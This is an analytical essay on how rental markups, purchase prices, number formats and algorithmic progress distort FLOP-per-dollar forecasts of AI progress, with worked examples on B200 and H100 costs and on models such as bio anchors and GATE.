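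The B200's support for FP4, a format with four bits per number, can change the comparison the most. The B200's peak FP4 speed is about 9,000 teraFLOPS without sparsity. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so its best alternative is FP8, at 1,979 teraFLOPS. A customer whose model works equally well in both formats gets 4.5 times as many operations per hour from the B200 for 2.2 times the rent, so each operation costs about half as much. For a training run that needs BF16, the saving is still less than 2 percent. Epoch AI's bit-adjusted performance measure also does not count FP4 as an improvement.

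Measured costs lie between these extremes. Ornn used 1 September rents to estimate the cost of running models for live users, when chips can't always stay busy. On Llama-2-70B, a million output tokens cost $0.39 on a B200 and $0.68 on an H100, a saving of 43 percent. On gpt-oss-120b, they cost $0.47 and $0.64, a saving of 27 percent. So Blackwell made some rented AI services cheaper to run, even when peak BF16 speed suggested almost no benefit.

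According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers of Blackwell systems get roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. The lower figure implies a price of about $37,000 for a Blackwell chip in a rack, compared with $26,000 for an H100. At these prices, four years of rent at October rates would total about 6.1 times the purchase price for the B200 and 3.9 times for the H100. Switching from H100s to B200s would therefore show up as a large improvement in a forecaster's hardware series, but a customer renting in the spot market would gain almost nothing in BF16 performance per dollar.

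Smaller buyers also get a worse deal on hardware. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* introduces an index of asking prices for eight-chip servers, which lists a new H100 server at $40,555 per chip and a B300 server at $68,035. The B300 has about the same BF16 speed as the B200, so at these prices it offers only 1.36 times as many BF16 FLOP/s per dollar as an H100. Much of what it adds is memory and FP4 speed, which a BF16 comparison leaves out.

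The earlier cost formula gives a rough estimate of how much scarcity had raised the B200's rent. If the server and network add the same proportion to the chip's price as in the worked example, a $37,000 chip costs about $64,000 to install. With the example's other assumptions unchanged, the competitive rent is about $4.20 an hour. The October rent of $6.45 was 1.5 times that, or about 1.35 times the competitive rent if installed costs had risen by 15 percent.

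The largest customers probably pay much less than this. SemiAnalysis estimates that a typical four- or five-year contract with an AI laboratory earns the provider an annual percentage return in the teens. That return adds little to the rent, so a laboratory with such a contract could pay close to the competitive rent for Blackwell chips, while a smaller company renting by the hour paid about 50% more.

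## What markups do to forecasts based on FLOP per dollar

Forecasts that treat compute as the main driver of AI progress usually contain one multiplication:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion for a training run on H100s at 40 percent utilisation. It gets 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP if it buys the chips at $30,000 each, uses them for four years and pays for nothing else. It gets 7.2 × 10^26 if it rents them at $2 an hour. A forecaster then projects growth in spending and FLOP per dollar until their product passes a threshold, such as the compute a certain kind of AI might need.

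Suppose the threshold is 10^28 FLOP, spending grows 2.4 times a year and FLOP per dollar grows 49 percent a year. A forecast that uses the purchase price then reaches the threshold in 1.4 years, while one that uses the rental price reaches it in 2.1 years, about eight months later. In other forecasts the difference can be years or almost nothing, depending on what else is growing.

### The prices inside the models

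Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI by comparing AI training with biological processes, such as a human brain's learning over a lifetime. To turn that requirement into a date, the report projected better algorithms, cheaper computation and a greater willingness to spend, as Epoch AI explains in a summary. Cotra's model starts in 2025 with 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and $1 billion for the most expensive training run. FLOP per dollar then doubles every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 10^24.

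This model uses a single number for the price of compute, so that number has to include any overhead or markup. Its figure for 2025 is about what a customer renting that year might have got, since an H100 rented at $3.60 an hour and run at 40 percent utilisation provides 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18, which is close to what a purchased H100 provides if it runs at full speed for four years and the chip is the only expense.

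The second figure is 9.5 times the first, which equals eight years of hardware progress at Cotra's rate. But the earlier estimates for one H100 differ by a factor of 12, depending on whether it is bought or rented and whether utilisation is 40 or 100 percent, so two forecasters could disagree by this much while agreeing about every chip on the market.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. That seems sensible, because the distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, while a factor of two in price is 0.3 orders of magnitude.

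*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, in a tournament on existential risk. The tournament asked for the lowest price of one GFLOPS on a widely used processor, which is a hardware price. Converted to FLOP per dollar, the superforecasters' median for 2024 is 7 × 10^17, above Cotra's original figure for 2025. But their medians imply that FLOP per dollar doubles every 4.1 years, so Cotra's original projection overtakes theirs in about 2032 and is seven times as high by 2050. Over 25 years, the difference in trend matters much more than the difference in starting price.

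Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimates how quickly AI will go from one level of ability to a much higher one, a transition known as takeoff. It divides the gap between the two levels, measured in effective compute, by the rate at which software research, hardware research and spending close it. The hardware estimates are based on purchased chips. According to *GATE*, which borrows several of Davidson's methods, Davidson used GPU data from 2006 to 2022 to estimate how strongly hardware efficiency responds to research. A constant markup would delay the start and end of takeoff by similar amounts, so it would hardly change its length.

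*GATE* starts from the purchase price of one GPU, an H100, which it puts at $30,000 in the main text and $40,000 in the appendix. Either price gives about 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, and the model allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty around that figure. *GATE* lists cooling, power delivery, networking, electricity, maintenance, software and specialised staff as extra costs of large clusters, but its starting figure includes none of them. Adding the server and network costs assumed in the earlier worked example would raise the installed cost of a $30,000 chip to about $52,000 and lower the figure to 6 × 10^17.

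*GATE* measures FLOP per year per dollar, because its dollar buys a machine that keeps working. If 30 percent of the remaining capacity is lost each year, a dollar that initially buys 10^18 FLOP per year yields about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 for a dollar of rent at $2 an hour. *GATE*'s yearly figure of 10^18 is therefore not directly comparable with Cotra's 4 × 10^17, which is a total.

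Some recent models don't use a price. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. It models research speed rather than full timelines, and its input is the quantity of compute. A price is needed only to work out how much research compute a budget can buy.

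Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a critic, Crox, compared forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Crox treats longer training runs as a source of growth separate from spending on chips and the price of compute. That is right for a laboratory that owns its chips, because the same cluster does more work on a longer run. With a rental budget, it would count run length twice, because a run that lasts twice as long also costs twice as much.

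### GATE's rising cost of expanding quickly

Buying one more H100 barely affects its price, but doubling an economy's stock of AI chips in a year will cause shortages of factories, lithography machines and specialised materials. A new chip factory takes about two years to go from construction to production. *GATE* therefore makes compute more expensive when the whole stock grows faster.

Let x be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With *GATE*'s default settings, an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years, its equation simplifies to:

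average cost / list price = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

The next unit costs (1 + 2x)^3 times the list price.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, relative to list price | Cost of the next unit, relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

(*GATE*'s appendix overstates this effect in an example. With an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, it says that a year's investment equal to the value of the stock would lose around 70 percent to these costs. By *GATE*'s own equation, the loss is 27 percent.)

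The curve looks too steep for 2025. *GATE* begins that year with investment of $200 billion a year and 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI. If the stock in the equation is that 10^28 FLOP a year, new compute costs about 16 times the list price, and the $200 billion adds capacity of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips in 2025 was $196 billion. At peak speed, those chips can do about 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, nearly 40 times the capacity added in *GATE*.

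Part of the difference comes from the starting stock, which *GATE* reduces to about a tenth of the world's theoretical capacity because not all of it is available for AI. But even with 10^29 FLOP a year, the top of *GATE*'s range, compute costs about four times the list price. *GATE* may also count some scarcity twice, because an H100 price of $30,000 or $40,000 already includes whatever extra NVIDIA could charge during a shortage.

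This multiplier affects a forecast much as a markup does. If the stock keeps growing at the same rate, the multiplier stays constant and doesn't affect the trend. If growth slows from 50 to 25 percent a year, the multiplier falls from 3.8 to 2.0, and FLOP per dollar nearly doubles without any improvement in chips.

### A constant ratio delays the date

Let C be affordable compute today at the purchase price, X the threshold and g the yearly growth rate of affordable compute in natural logarithms. At the purchase price, compute reaches the threshold at time t, where:

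C × e^(g × t) = X

If renting costs k times as much and k never changes, a renter gets C / k today and reaches the same threshold at a later time s:

(C / k) × e^(g × s) = X

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(g × (s − t)) = k, so:

delay = s − t = ln(k) / g

The growth rate is the same in both equations, so k changes only the date.

The delay depends on every source of compute growth in the forecast, because each adds its logarithmic rate to g. Cottier and colleagues found that renting cost about twice as much as owning, so the table uses k = 2.

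| What grows | g | Delay from a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance, 49% a year | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Hardware, and spending at 2.4 times a year | 1.27 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, spending at 2.4 times and algorithmic efficiency at 6 times a year | 3.07 | 2.7 months |

The last row measures the threshold in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as extra FLOP. Sixfold a year is fast compared with the findings of the studies that *GATE* cites, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the delay would be just under four months.

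The spending rate describes the cost of individual training runs up to 2023, and more recent growth rates for the whole industry have been both above and below it. In constant dollars, spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks went from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. It tripled in 2024 and grew by a factor of 1.6 in 2025. Growth then sped up again, and NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026 was 2.03 times that of a year earlier.

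If hardware price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, a twofold markup delays the forecast by nine months when spending grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, and by about seven and a half months when spending doubles each year. If algorithms also improve sixfold a year, the delay is about three months in either case. These spending growth rates are for the whole industry, and the budget for the largest single training run could grow faster or slower.

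Spending can't grow this fast for long. At 2.4 times a year, a $1 billion training run would become a $1 trillion run in eight years. Once spending levels off, g falls back towards the rate for hardware and algorithms, and a markup delays the forecast date by more. The delay depends on g around the threshold date, which in a forecast for 2040 could be much lower than today's. *GATE* assumes a similar slowdown in hardware. Price-performance can rise by at most a factor of 100,000, and its growth slows as it approaches that limit. After the first tenfold improvement, hardware progresses at 80 percent of the rate it would have without a limit.

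A constant markup does not change the forecast date when, as is common, the forecaster starts from the number of FLOP used in the largest training run and multiplies it by growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar. The markup cancels because the starting number already reflects what the laboratory could afford. Dividing that number by two to account for cloud prices would count the markup twice.

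The formula fails when compute also drives research. In Greenblatt's model, halving research compute with the same staff slows software progress by 27 percent, since 0.5^0.45 is 0.73. A laboratory that pays twice as much per FLOP on the same budget falls further behind each year, rather than staying a fixed number of months behind. If progress gets harder as software improves, as *GATE* assumes, the slower laboratory eventually returns to the same growth rate and the gap stops growing, but its software remains less efficient.

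### A changing ratio distorts the trend

Forecasters often estimate the growth rate from past prices. If they use rents and the rent-to-hardware ratio changed in the meantime, part of their trend is the change in the ratio. If it moves from m0 to m1 over T years, the earlier relation between the two growth rates becomes:

measured growth = hardware growth − ln(m1 / m0) / T

These rates are also logarithmic. One log point is 0.01 on this scale, which is close to 1 percent only for small changes.

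A markup ratio that falls from 4 to 2 adds ln(2) = 0.69, or 69 log points, to measured growth in FLOP per dollar. That is 35 log points a year if the fall takes two years, almost as much as hardware progress, and 3.5 a year if it takes twenty. The table covers the case where hardware really improves by 49 percent a year and the forecaster extends the measured trend for ten years.

| Years in which the ratio falls from 4 to 2 | Bias, log points a year | Measured growth a year | Error in FLOP per dollar after ten years |
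|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 111% | 32 times too high |
| 5 | 14 | 71% | 4 times too high |
| 20 | 3.5 | 54% | 1.4 times too high |

The forecaster with two years of data is in effect assuming that the ratio will halve every two years for a decade, from 2 to 0.06. By then, providers would be renting out chips for a small fraction of what they paid for them.

This has already happened on a smaller scale. Between early 2023 and October 2025, the H100's ratio fell from about 3.5 to 2.3, which added about 17 log points a year to its FLOP per dollar of rent. A forecaster who extended that trend would have been wrong within months, because rents rose in 2026.

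Even when the ratio's history is unknown, the error can be roughly bounded. If the ratio always stays between 2 and 6, it can change by at most a factor of three, or 110 log points. Over two years, the bias could be as large as 55 log points a year in either direction, but it can't exceed 11 over ten years or 5.5 over twenty. Prices for a single chip in 2026 imply ratios close to both 2 and 6, so short rental series are nearly useless for measuring hardware progress, while very long ones can be acceptable.

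A purchase-price series avoids this problem but can still be out of date. *GATE* starts with hardware progress of 27.5 log points a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year is equivalent to 40 log points. The gap compounds to a factor of two in under six years and 3.5 in ten. For a ten-year forecast, updating the trend matters more than deciding whether to include a twofold markup.

### Choosing a price for the question

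A laboratory planning a training budget needs the price it will pay over the period of the plan. This is the contract rate if it has a long contract, or the user cost of the whole cluster plus energy, buildings and staff if it owns its chips. Using spot prices instead can cause large errors. In October 2026 the spot price of a B200 was $6.45 an hour, while the earlier cost formula gives a competitive rent of roughly $4.20. At 40 percent utilisation, the spot price gives 5.0 × 10^17 BF16 FLOP per dollar and the competitive rent gives 7.7 × 10^17. An outsider who divided a large laboratory's budget by the spot price could therefore underestimate its compute by about a third.

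A start-up that wants 64 chips next month needs a current quote for a specific chip, number format and contract length. Hardware trends are of little use to it, because changes in the markup over a few months can easily outweigh a 49 percent annual improvement, and the start-up may not be able to get the new chips that produce the improvement.

When one domestic company rents chips from another, the markup moves money between them but doesn't change how many chips the country has. A government planner estimating national capacity should therefore use the installed purchase price, including servers and networking. With the shares in the earlier example, only $58 billion of a $100 billion hardware budget goes on chips, so a planner who divides the whole budget by the chip price will overestimate capacity by 73 percent. Buildings and power plants would take a further share.

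The chip designer's margin needs separate treatment because much of NVIDIA's margin is income to the United States, while all of it is a cost to a country that imports the chips. Rent is also a real national cost for a country that relies on foreign clouds. Existing capacity is easier to estimate by counting chips than by dividing past spending by a price, though Epoch AI warns that its counts cover chips sold, including some that are not yet running and some that have failed or been retired.

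The best of these measures for studying long-run hardware progress is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, in one number format and over as many years as possible. The maker's gross margin should accompany it. Cloud prices can help check whether customers received the gains.

A forecaster can use purchase prices for the growth rate and a current contract price for the starting level, as long as they assume a constant ratio between the two and state that assumption. Switching from one price to the other partway through a series is an error, because the jump will look like progress or decline.

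### When a FLOP is a poor unit

All the formulas above treat every FLOP as equal, which can be far from what a customer gets because of memory limits. When a language model generates text with 16-bit weights, the chip reads two bytes from memory for each weight and does about two operations with it per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore does about one operation per byte read, multiplied by the number of tokens it generates in parallel.

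An H100 can do 295 BF16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to generate about 295 tokens in parallel, for example by serving 295 users at once. With 30 users it can't exceed about 10 percent of its peak speed, so at $2 an hour, a dollar of rent buys at most 1.8 × 10^17 useful FLOP. Reading each conversation's stored context lowers this further.

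Memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed also improve at different rates. An H100 does 3.2 times as many BF16 operations per second as an A100 but reads memory only 1.6 times as fast, so a series based on peak FLOP overstates the gain by a factor of two for work limited by bandwidth. The B200's peak rates work out to about 281 operations per byte read, close to the H100's ratio, so the two measures agree better for that generation. Training is less limited by bandwidth because it processes many tokens at once.

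The number format can change the FLOP count and the bill by different amounts. In December 2026, a statement by Anthropic about how much compute its Claude models had used led the commenter Vladimir Nesov to lower an earlier guess about some of them, in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The earlier guess was 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. The new one has about a quarter as many FLOP but about half as many H100s, partly because it assumes BF16, in which each operation takes twice as long, and partly because it assumes lower utilisation. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show that uncertainty about the format and utilisation can be as large as a twofold markup.

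The number format may matter more with Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Nesov puts Rubin's FP8 speed at 4.4 times its BF16 speed, compared with about twice on older chips. If laboratories move from BF16 to FP8 training when they adopt Rubin, a series based on BF16 speeds will leave out more than half of the increase in operations per second.

### When algorithms matter more than price

Anthropic's statement came from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

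*GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used at most twice that, although they were far more capable. The largest ones may have used more, as Nesov points out. At October 2026 rental prices for H100s and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million. On purchased H100s, it costs about $60 million, counting only the price of the chips, spread over four years. Neither figure is much help in predicting how good the model will be.

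Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training stages, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can produce such differences. Because it also uses compute, the examples show that pretraining alone can't explain the gains, but not that the gains came without extra compute.

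If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, hardware price-performance contributes 13 percent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Spending growth at its historical rate contributes 29 percent and algorithms 58 percent. Getting the hardware trend wrong by half would change total growth by only 7 percent, whereas assuming that algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year instead of sixfold would lower it by 29 percent.

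Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent, which they are not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly between those points, a laboratory that can afford only half as much compute also loses a little of the algorithmic gain, so its effective compute falls by a factor of 2.16 instead of 2. In this example, the dependence only slightly increases the effective compute lost to a markup.

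Research is probably the stronger link between the two. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so some algorithmic progress results from spending on chips. The evaluator METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share would fall below half if Anthropic also expanded its research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. FLOP per dollar can therefore help determine how soon a better model arrives, even if it is a poor measure of what one finished model costs.

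### The price of a benchmark score

A customer who wants a task done may care more about the price of the answer than the price of a FLOP. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

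Hardware progress of 49 percent a year accounts for only 16 percent of this decline on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a nearly ninefold yearly fall to other causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models and attributed it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Dividing out the same hardware progress leaves a decline of 3.4 to 6.7 times a year.

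These prices also include markups, charged by AI companies rather than clouds. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Such a markup would change over time and bias the trend most for the newest abilities. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the fall in price at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, with the fastest falls in the most recent year of data.

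Subsidies could bias the trend in the same direction. Nils Lehr, a reader of the 2026 article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money may account for part of the fall in prices. Subsidies can't be the main explanation over a long period. Roodman and Bye think the decline may have continued at a similar rate for five years. Changes in markups and subsidies could explain half of that decline, in logarithmic terms, only if the ratio of price to cost had fallen about 600-fold.

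Another reader, Mira, argued that open-ended work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so the cost of a completed task probably falls much more slowly. Since wages don't fall 13-fold a year, this seems right wherever people still do the checking.

For a company predicting when an existing ability will become cheap enough to use, the cost of reaching a given score is a much better guide than FLOP per dollar. It can't replace FLOP per dollar in a forecast of new abilities, because a score that no model has reached has no price. To predict when a model could reach that score, a forecaster still has to estimate how much compute training will take, what that compute will cost and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.
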